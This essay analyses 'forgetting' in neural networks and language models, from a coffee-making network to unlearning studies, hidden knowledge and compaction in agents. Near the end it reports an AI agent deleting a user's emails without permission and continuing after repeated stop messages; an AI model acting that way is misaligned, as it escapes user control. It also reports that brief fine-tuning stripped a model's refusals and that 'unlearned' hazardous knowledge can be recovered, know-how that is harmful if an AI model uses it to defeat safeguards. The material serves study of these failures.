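Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding a small random number to each hidden activation after every action. They assumed that distraction works like this, though they could point to Reason's view that slips come from interference by unrelated thoughts.

A made-up example with two hidden units instead of fifty shows what the noise can do. Suppose that while the network adds cream, its hidden pattern is (0.70, 0.30) if the sugar is in and (0.50, 0.50) if it is not. (In the real network both patterns change at every step.) The sugar is in, and then noise pushes the pattern about:

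| Moment | Hidden pattern | Distance from "sugar in" | Distance from "no sugar yet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning to the cream | (0.70, 0.30) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Opening the carton | (0.62, 0.36) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Stirring | (0.56, 0.43) | 0.19 | 0.09 |

By the time the cream is stirred in, the pattern is closer to the one for a cup without sugar, so the network will probably do what it learned to do in that case and start adding sugar.

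Botvinick and Plaut measured these distances in ten runs in which the real network added sugar a second time. As the network added cream, its hidden pattern moved away from the usual pattern for "sugar in" and towards the one for "no sugar yet". On average, it became closer to the "no sugar yet" pattern several steps before the error. The network's behaviour didn't show this at the time, because opening a carton and pouring from it are the same whether or not there is sugar in the cup. The confusion affected behaviour only when the cream was in and the next action depended on the sugar.

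The two reference patterns are also closest to each other in the middle of adding cream, where noise can most easily turn one into the other, and they move apart towards the end. When Botvinick and Plaut added a burst of noise at a single step near the end of a sub-task, the network made no errors. The same amount of noise in the middle led to many errors, which appeared at the next transition between sub-tasks.

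This gave them a non-obvious prediction about people. Interruptions should do more harm in the middle of a sub-task, when there is nothing to decide, than when a person has to decide what to do next. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) had people make coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions, and they made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a sub-task. This is better evidence for the network than its resemblance to the diaries, because Botvinick and Plaut already knew about the diaries when they built it.

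### Comparison with healthy people and with patients

With a little noise, the network's errors looked much like those in the diaries. They came mainly at the transitions between sub-tasks, and were usually complete sub-tasks in the wrong place. The network added sugar again, left it out, or added cream to tea.

When the network adds cream to tea, it has slipped from making tea into making coffee, which is a case of capture. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with different proportions of the two drinks, then had it make tea with the same amount of noise each time. The odds of adding cream were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. When the network had made coffee more often in training, its hidden pattern had to move less before it added cream.

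The comparison with healthy people covers only the kinds of error and when they occur. Botvinick and Plaut chose noise levels that produced fewer than one error every two runs, which is still far more than most people make at home. They acknowledged that much of the available information about everyday slips is anecdotal.

There are better figures for patients with action disorganisation syndrome, which can follow brain damage and makes everyday tasks involving several objects difficult. The neuropsychologist Myrna Schwartz and colleagues measured the share of one patient's actions at breakfast that did not belong to any completed sub-task. The share was roughly half about a month after the condition began, and it fell gradually as he recovered. In the network, the same share rose smoothly with noise, from 1% at a noise variance of 0.10 to 11% at 0.30 and 58% at 0.50. At the highest noise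 levels, the network spent much of its time picking things up and putting them down again, as severely affected patients do.

Omissions make up a larger share of errors in patients who make more errors overall. The network reproduced this pattern, whereas Cooper and Shallice's model of 2000 had not. But the network seems to leave out too much. At a noise variance of 0.20, omissions made up 77% of its errors, compared with 30 to 40% in most studies of patients. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some patients with very high error rates do mostly make omissions and the methods of counting differed.

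### The dispute over goals

Botvinick and Plaut wrote that an observer may find it useful to describe the network's behaviour in terms of schemas, but the network itself doesn't contain any. It has no special representations of goals either. It starts adding sugar because its hidden pattern and the scene in front of it lead to that action.

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, took this to mean that schemas and goals are epiphenomenal in routine behaviour, that is, that they describe what a system does but don't help cause it. They defended the traditional view that schemas and goals are causes, and compared the network with their own hierarchical model. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*. They called the critique careful and constructive, but said Cooper and Shallice had mistaken several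 superficial features of the network's implementation for fundamental points of theory.

The network's lack of goals matters more for the everyday words. Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2004 that it can behave as if it had goals. It keeps sipping until the cup is empty, and it uses the sugar packet and the bowl interchangeably. They added that many routines, such as going for a walk, have no obvious goal, and that a model that needs a goal for everything will struggle with them. But the network treats the packet and the bowl alike because both appeared in the same places in its training. A person who wants sweet coffee and finds neither may look for honey, even if they have never put honey in coffee, and it is natural to explain this by what they want. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that people sometimes set themselves explicit goals, and suggested adding units to represent them.

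*A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also faults the network for failing to account for goal-directed behaviour and for learning in a way that nobody plausibly could. The paper proposes a system of two networks that learns by reinforcement, from rewards for its actions instead of a correct answer at every step. To account for the slow learning, Botvinick and Plaut preferred to think of the training as the gradual consolidation of a routine that another, faster memory system had already learned. This makes the 20,000 training passes less strange, but it doesn't explain how a person makes coffee for the first time.

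People also seem to be more flexible than the network. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted a routine fairly easily when circumstances changed, and their choice of action depended on more than which steps usually go together. This suggests that goals play some role, though laboratory routines may be less ingrained than making coffee at home.

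Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a schema. If a schema has to be a separate part that could be removed on its own, the network has none. But the hidden patterns for adding sugar follow nearly the same course in tea and in coffee, and they lead to the same actions. Someone who only requires a schema to fill the right role could call this shared course a schema, spread over fifty units that also do other work.

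### What "it forgot that it had added the sugar" refers to

The parts of Cooper and Shallice's model have labels, so it should be easy to say what forgetting the sugar consists in. If the model leaves the sugar out, the unit for adding sugar did not become active enough, and if it starts on the sugar again, that unit is active when it should not be. Neither is quite the same as forgetting that the sugar is in. The closest thing to a memory of that is whatever registers that the model has achieved the sub-goal, and Botvinick and Plaut objected that Cooper and Shallice had stipulated this without explaining how it worked.

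In the network, the sentence refers to a drift from one pattern to another that normally follows a different history. The drift is a real internal event, which a researcher can measure before it affects behaviour. There is also evidence that such differences cause actions. Botvinick and Plaut kept the scene fixed at the end of adding sugar to tea, and moved the hidden pattern step by step towards the one for coffee. The unit for putting down the spoon became less active, and the unit for turning to the cream carton became more active, until the network chose the cream carton instead. With Network A, it was unclear how one spread-out piece of information could be at work while another in the same weights was idle. Here, a difference spread over many units changed the action while the weights and the scene stayed the same.

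The network loses a temporary record of what it has done in this run. It has not forgotten how to make coffee, because the noise changes only its activations, not its weights. This looks like a loss of storage rather than a failure of access, since the record was nowhere else and the cup looks the same either way. A person in the same position could taste the coffee or look for an empty packet.

The hidden pattern comes to resemble the pattern for a cup without sugar, rather than just going blank, so one might say that the network now falsely believes that the sugar isn't in. Amaya, who doubts that slips involve passing false beliefs, would presumably resist this. The pattern could also be an intention. Every coffee sequence in the training included sugar, so whenever the cream was in and the sugar wasn't, adding sugar came next. Nothing the network learned required it to distinguish "the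 sugar isn't in" from "now add the sugar". Chalmers's point about interpretation applies here, since even someone who knows that the pattern has to do with missing sugar can't tell whether the attitude is a belief or an intention. Training the network on some customers who take cream but no sugar would help to separate the two.

The network's kind of forgetting doesn't explain every slip. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who meant to lock the door without putting the chain on, but put it on while thinking that they didn't want to. This person hadn't lost track of anything. The network has only one set of hidden units, and these select its actions directly, so it can't represent the intended action while carrying out a different one.

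Botvinick and Plaut could simulate the sugar slip from start to finish without labelling any part "belief", because the weights, the scene and the noise determine every step. They use "forget" only to describe the result, and they put it in quotation marks. A full simulation of a brain wouldn't need such labels either, so their absence doesn't show that the word is false. "Forgot" fits rather well, because the network had the information, lost it, and added more sugar as a result.

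"Believed" fits less well because the network's pattern only helps to choose the next action, whereas Carol's belief that the water is safe affects what she drinks, what she tells guests and what she concludes about the pipes. The problem is not that the pattern is spread out. If a larger system also used the pattern to answer questions about the cup and to work out whether to buy more sugar, the case for calling it a belief would be much better. Even then, we could not tell from the everyday words how far the pattern had drifted, or why an interruption while pouring the cream is worse than one after stirring it in.

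## Facts a language model has lost or only fails to produce

The network that made coffee lost a temporary record held only in its activations, while its weights stayed the same. People usually say that a language model has forgotten a fact when it stops answering correctly after someone changes its weights. They also say that a model doesn't know a fact when it answers wrongly without such a change. In either case, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the model may still hold it but fail to produce it.

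### Old sums and new ones

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to single digits, and then to add 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network "catastrophically" forgot its sums with 1. In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen imitated a classic study of human memory. People forget gradually in that study, but the network again forgot abruptly. The interference rule from the network with three weights helps explain why, since a training step on one fact changes the answers to all facts with overlapping inputs.

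These experiments measured whether the network still gave the old answers. Some researchers also measured savings, which is how much less training the network needs to relearn the old material than it needed to learn it at first. If it took 100 passes the first time and 20 the second, the savings are 80%. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes work by Phil Hetherington that used savings to measure forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) notes that early networks showed savings, and that training them on unrelated associations could even bring forgotten ones back. So a network that got every old sum wrong might still have kept much of what it had learned.

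### Forgetting that a little training undoes

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this in a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in a test set. After training on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none of them. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. It's hard to believe that the first ten examples erased the model's extensive safety training, but the last ten may have taught it to refuse afresh.

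To rule out this kind of explanation in the case of facts, Zheng and colleagues trained a new network on 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university and four other attributes. They trained it next on questions and answers about the same people, and then on questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data. Within 150 training steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

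They then took copies of the network from different stages, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves didn't overlap, so a network that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%. Comparing these scores with the earlier fall to 10% understates the recovery, because the fall was measured on only the first fragment of each answer, while the recovered scores required the whole answer to be right.

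Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They describe task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. This can't be literal addition, since the network had nearly all of the knowledge but could use little of it. Keeping the network's lowest layers fixed during the new training prevented some of the damage, raising accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

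### How many facts can disappear together

The term "task alignment" identifies what the network lost but not what changed inside it. Palit and colleagues offer a more specific account. They trained a network on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, giving each group its own half of the possible answers, such as hometowns. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. The network's recall of facts about A collapsed, partly returned, and later declined slowly. The new training never mentioned anyone in A, so the facts that returned must have been in the weights throughout.

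They explain this with a simpler network in which each fact *i* has an input, or key, of the form

**k**ᵢ = √*α* **μ** + √(1 − *α*) **e**ᵢ

Here **μ** is a part that all keys share, **e**ᵢ is a part specific to the fact, and *α* sets how much the keys share. In a language model, keys would share a part because questions about hometowns differ only in the name. When the lists are long, the specific parts of two keys are almost orthogonal, so the dot product of any two keys is close to *α*. By the interference rule, a training step on one new fact pushes the network's response to every old fact in about the same direction. If all the new answers come from one half, these pushes add up, and the network starts to favour that half whatever the question.

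A made-up example shows how this can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose an old person comes from Boston. Denver is another answer from the old half, Lisbon is from the new half, and the network gives the answer with the highest score:

| Answer | At first | After a common shift | After a common shift and slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Denver | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lisbon | 1 | 7 | 7 |

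The common shift has added 6 to Lisbon, so the network gives the wrong answer. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, and subtracting the 6 would restore the right answer. In the last column, the scores for this particular fact have also changed, so subtracting the shift produces Denver and the fact is lost.

The shift can reverse because language models contain layers that rescale each list of activations to a standard size. If the part of the list shared across facts is large, rescaling leaves the part that distinguishes one fact from another small. This helps at the start of the new training, when the distinguishing parts lead to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, a large shared part interferes with recalling them, and further training shrinks it.

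When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the scores of the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Removing one direction from the change to each table of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In one run, they had taught this model about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. The old facts never came back on their own in that run, but the edit still recovered most of them. So a model may still hold a fact even if it never produces that fact again during training. They studied only one such model, however.

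In their results, "forgetting" inside a network can mean either that a single shift hides many facts at once or that slow drift damages facts individually. Henry's case looks more like drift, since he lost only his belief about the car keys.

### Removing facts on purpose

Developers use the term "unlearning" for making a model forget something it has learned, such as how to make a biological weapon. One method reverses the usual training step on the unwanted texts, which increases the model's error on them, and trains normally on other texts to protect the rest of its knowledge. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's activations on harmful prompts and preserves them on harmless ones. A third trains the model on incorrect answers.

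All of these can make a model answer badly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to know whether they also remove the information. They define removal by comparing what happened with what might have happened. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the model's original weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights it leaves behind would not have been predictably different:

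*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

*Y* is the answer, *θ* is the original weights, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This clearly defines what it means for a fact to be gone from storage, without requiring that the fact was ever a separate item. But nobody can check it directly, because that would require training many models in worlds with different dates.

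Deeb and Roger therefore used a test that an attacker could carry out. They chose facts where knowing some doesn't help you guess the others, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They had a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. If the model recovered the facts in the fifth group, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining hadn't included them.

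Most of the unlearned facts came back after retraining. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned from ordinary text, this recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. The rate slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and a model can score points by guessing. If the original model got 80% right and guessing alone would give 25%, an 88% recovery rate means a score of about 70%, which restores about four-fifths of the original model's margin above chance.

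Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then tried to make it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods did much better on these facts, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU's rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are more superficial and easier to reverse. If so, many tests that use invented facts make unlearning methods look better than they are.

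One of their experiments shows that the test can detect a fact the model certainly still has. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then did the unlearning by changing only the second half, and its score on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell to 35%. The first half still contained everything it had learned, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought the score back to 83%.

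The test is less informative when it recovers nothing. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering some would not help recover the others.

Later work on common shifts by Palit and colleagues may explain why retraining on other facts is so effective, though they did not study unlearning. If unlearning works mainly by moving many facts together, then moving some of them back should bring back the rest. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen unlearning methods, notes that some methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the input, filter the model's reasoning or edit its activations while it runs. By Deeb and Roger's definition, these methods cannot remove anything from the weights, however well they suppress the answer. According to *K-Bench*, methods that do change the weights usually rely on the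 assumption that the model's answers to a set of test questions are a good enough sign of what it has kept.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model may also fail to produce a fact when nobody has tried to make it forget. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more facts than they express. They first had to say what it means for a model to know an answer. Their definition compares every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one:

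*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities in the model's output, such as the probability that it will generate an answer, or that it will call the answer correct when asked. Internal scores can use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

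One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
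| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities of generating the answers rank the correct answer higher in three pairs, so *K* is 3/8, whereas the probe ranks it higher in all eight. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the model whether each answer was correct and ranked the answers by the resulting probabilities, *K* was 5/8.

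They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer by hand if it had not appeared. The probe gave a higher *K* than any external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to ordering 70% of the pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

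For 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct and the model gave the listed answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one. This would be hard to explain if the probe merely favoured answers the model is likely to give, because it would then have ranked these answers near the bottom.

Gekhman and colleagues describe such a model as knowing the answer perfectly. But the probe reads activations that the model computes after receiving both the question and a candidate answer, so this is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling one. The ranking also doesn't show how confident the probe is. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo", less than an even chance of being correct, and ranked it only slightly ahead of "BMW Group". Someone who thinks each of six answers is probably wrong, but correctly picks the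 least unlikely one, knows something about buses without clearly believing that Volvo makes this one.

### Facts that come back with the original passage

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated stored facts from accessible ones without looking at activations, which let them test models whose weights are secret. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, one direction is to ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the other is to ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

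A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. It counted as having encoded a fact if it passed at least one of the two questions that included the passage, and as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions that did not include it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out some reasoning before answering.

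Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and the outcomes were independent. It would pass at least one of two questions 84% of the time, but all of four questions only about 13% of the time. Real outcomes are not independent, but the size of the gap still depends on how many questions a model must pass.

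The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence that models can store facts they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that when models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't give without reasoning. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was at most 20%. If the models had mostly been guessing or deriving the answers, their ability to complete the original passage would probably have mattered less. The facts were also simple and needed no chain of inferences, so the reasoning presumably helped the models retrieve them. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

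Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models produce simple facts that they could otherwise practically never produce. But a model that invents a related fact while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that models don't by default reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this.

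Language models sometimes fail to answer a question because they have not stored the fact. Among Gemma 3 models of different sizes, the smallest (1 billion weights) had neither encoded nor learned to answer 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest (27 billion). The errors the largest model still made were much more often failures of recall.

### Facts that a model can give in only one direction

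Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can usually say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this. They tested models with invented celebrities, including Barrington. If every training sentence puts her name before the film, the model learns to go from the name to the film but not back.

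Language models learn by predicting the next word, which helps explain this. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that ordinary training doesn't solve the problem even with trillions of words, because so many facts are rare.

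The gap between recall on questions that follow the order of the source text and on questions that reverse it has narrowed but not closed. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. When it could reason first, the difference shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reversed questions.

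In multiple-choice tests, however, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one of them. But a model can pass such a test without an association from the club to the band. If the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and use the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning may help for the same reason, since a model can name some bands from Manchester and check each one.

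Elga and Rayo's account, in which information is available for some tasks and not for others, describes this failure better than the everyday word "forgot", because the language model may never have had a way of getting from the film to Barrington. In their table, "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed the film?" would have different rows.

### What each test can show

| Test | If it brings out the fact | If it doesn't |
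|---|---|---|
| Cueing, for example with the original passage | The model holds the fact, unless the cue gave it away | A different cue might work |
| Relearning speed | Something remains, if a model that never learned the fact takes longer | The training may be too weak, or someone may have made the model hard to retrain |
| Retraining on other facts | The fact was hidden, if the other facts offer no clue to it | Each fact may be hidden separately |
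| Reading activations | The activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones | The weights may hold the fact in a form that the probe can't read |
| Recognition, compared with recall | The model can use the fact to check an answer | The model may have the information but fail to use it in choosing |

Psychologists found traces of "forgotten" word pairs in people by measuring how quickly they relearned them. Relearning speed is hard to interpret in a language model without a comparison. If a model recovers a fact after forty steps, one needs to know how many steps a similar model would take if it had never encountered the fact. Deeb and Roger preferred retraining on other facts partly for this reason. They also warn that some unlearning methods deliberately slow down retraining, which would make the model relearn a fact more slowly without removing it.

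Failing to find a fact in a model's activations is also only weak evidence that the model has lost it. Probes do poorly on models that have undergone RMU, but people can still extract the supposedly missing information with cleverly written prompts. A probe uses the activations the network computes for one input, and RMU works by disturbing those activations.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss information a model has. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes identified the correct option more often than the models chose it.

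### Whether the test supplies the fact

A sceptic may object that these methods put the fact into the model instead of finding it there. Retraining can teach the model the fact, and a probe is a small model trained on correct answers.

The experiments already described answer this fairly well for retraining. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the random birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, little more than it would have got by guessing among four options. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested on separate questions. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the old facts returned without any training on similar old facts, so the training could not have supplied them. Another approach, used in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is to study what models can already do by training them with random rewards,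 which carry no information about which answers are right.

The objection is more serious for probes. Gekhman and colleagues made sure the questions they used to train the probe did not reveal the answers to the test questions. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each so that it had to learn to tell them apart. The probe, a simple classifier trained on 2,000 other questions, cannot have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58, but it could have learned a rule of thumb, such as preferring answers that share a word with the question.

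*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much such shortcuts can matter. When models had to produce answers, a simple method that used only ten superficial features of each answer did as well as probes or better on new material. When models had to judge whether an answer was valid, the relative scores they gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the answers well. A probe added 0.076 to the ranking score of a small model and only 0.008 to that of a larger one. The models' mistakes came mostly from a misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no". For example, a model might score "no" 2 points above "yes" for valid answers and 6 points above it for invalid ones. It would reject every answer, but its scores would still separate the valid ones from the invalid ones perfectly. On this view, much of what looks hidden inside a model can be found in its output when the output is taken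 to include these scores as well as the final word.

This doesn't refute *Inside-Out*. One of its external scores was how strongly the model preferred calling an answer correct to calling it incorrect, which ranks answers in the same way as the scores for "yes" and "no", and the probe still did better on every type of question. But Gekhman and colleagues did not report a comparison with superficial features of the answers, so some of the 40% gap may come from rules of thumb.

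One way to check is to test whether predicting a model's correctness requires its own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares predictions from the model's internal states with the best predictions from outside it. If the outside predictions are just as good, a probe of the internal states has probably picked up something about the question, such as how hard it is. The paper cites earlier work in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes of one particular model.

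The best comparison would be with an otherwise identical model that never saw the fact. This is easy to arrange for facts about invented people, but hardly possible for real subjects such as Volvo buses and Oasis. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of the gap between what models encode and what they express rarely check what the models saw in training. Without a record of the training data, showing that a fact is absent from the weights would not establish whether the model had forgotten it or never learned it.

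## An agent that disregards an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway. She sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

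One could say that the agent forgot Yue's instruction, overlooked it, ignored it, or mistakenly believed that it had her permission. The facts about birthdays and buses that language models fail to produce are in their weights, if they are anywhere. The model had Yue's instruction only as text in its input, so it should be easier to find out what happened to it.

### What Yue and others reported

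An agent of this kind is a program built around a language model. The program gives the model a record of the work so far, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the record, and repeats. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record nears that limit, the program replaces it with a short summary written by a model, a step engineers call compaction.

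Yue was using an agent called OpenClaw. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that her instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent then lost the instruction. Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

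Compaction may well explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it didn't stop. Yue's screenshot shows three messages telling it to stop, sent within about three minutes, while it went on running commands. By her account the compaction had already happened, so it couldn't have removed these messages. Perhaps the program didn't pass new messages to the model until it had finished what it was doing, or the model received them and continued.

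Someone on X suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's answer that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed some. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later told her it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence that it still had the instruction when it was deleting emails, because if her question mentioned the instruction, the model could have taken it from the question.

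### Five explanations

An instruction can fail to prevent an action in at least five ways, which can all look the same from outside.

| What went wrong | What an inspector would find | Closest everyday word |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction was no longer in the input | The text is missing from what the model received | Forgot |
| It was there but had little effect | Taking it out would hardly change what the model does | Overlooked |
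| It had an effect but something else outweighed it | Taking it out would make the action more likely still | Ignored |
| The model took it not to apply | The model represents the instruction, but treats this action as outside it or already approved | Mistakenly believed, about the instruction |
| The model misjudged its situation | The model represents the instruction and what it covers correctly, but gets the facts wrong | Mistakenly believed, about the world |

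To see how the second and third differ, suppose that a model deletes an email with probability σ(*a* − *b*), where σ is the logistic curve, *a* is the combined strength of everything that favours deleting, and *b* is the effect of the instruction. If *a* is 3, the model deletes the email 95% of the time without the instruction. With the instruction, the figure is still about 95% if *b* is 0.1, but falls to 73% if *b* is 2. One deleted email doesn't show which value *b* had, but a researcher can find out by running the model many times with and without the instruction.

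The last two explanations differ in whether the model is mistaken about the instruction or about the world. Yue's agent might have treated a message such as "keep going" as permission to delete, or it might have mistaken her real inbox for the test inbox.

### Losing an instruction in a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-enacted the incident with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and an inbox of 460 emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Compaction took place once the record passed 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words). A script then prompted the agent to continue, in one of five phrasings, without approving any deletions.

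The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary omitted it.

The hundred sessions came from 20 runs, each continued with all five phrasings. An agent that broke the rule in 10% of runs would complete 20 runs without a deletion about 12% of the time, so the absence of deletions before compaction is weaker evidence than it would be from 100 separate runs. A better comparison is another hundred sessions that started from the same summaries and mailboxes, but in which the script repeated the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 13 of these. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for much of the problem, but not all of it.

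In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions such as "when you give measurements, use metric" into long records. Summaries of those records kept 17% of the instructions on average. Starting an instruction with "This is an important constraint" usually helped, but not enough to make the summaries reliable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large context windows. An agent that has lost its limits can keep working competently, so the quality of its work does not reveal the loss.

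An agent can also comply with an instruction that is no longer in its input. Wang and colleagues tested 126 instructions from programmers' real requests for software changes. One method of shortening the record kept fewer than 1% of them, but the model still chose the compliant option in 80% of two-option questions afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, and the compliant option was presumably often the more natural one. Whether an agent obeys an instruction is therefore poor evidence of whether the instruction is in its input.

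"Forgot" describes the whole agent quite well when an instruction is lost, because the agent received the instruction, acted on it for a while and then no longer had it. The word fits the language model less well, because the model's weights are the same before and after compaction and it works only from the text it receives. After compaction, the model is like a nurse who starts a shift with a handover note that leaves out a patient's allergy. We wouldn't say that she forgot the allergy, because nobody told her about it. If the program keeps the old conversation in a file, the instruction is still stored, but the agent has lost access to it.

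### What attention weights show

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes instructions that compaction deletes from instructions that remain in the input but affect the agent less as the conversation grows. It cites a study by Gamage, who found that instructions not to do something weaken in this way and attributed the effect to "attention dilution".

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different places in its input. For the token it is working on, the model gives each available token *i* a score *s*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

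*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

It then adds up *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ over all these tokens, where **v**ᵢ is a list of numbers computed from token *i*. A model does this many times in parallel in each layer.

Suppose an instruction is a single token with a score of 8, and every other token has a score of 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, the instruction gets about 75% of the weight. Among 100,000, it gets about 3%, although its score hasn't changed. This is what dilution means. A trained model may still give relevant text a high enough score to make up for it.

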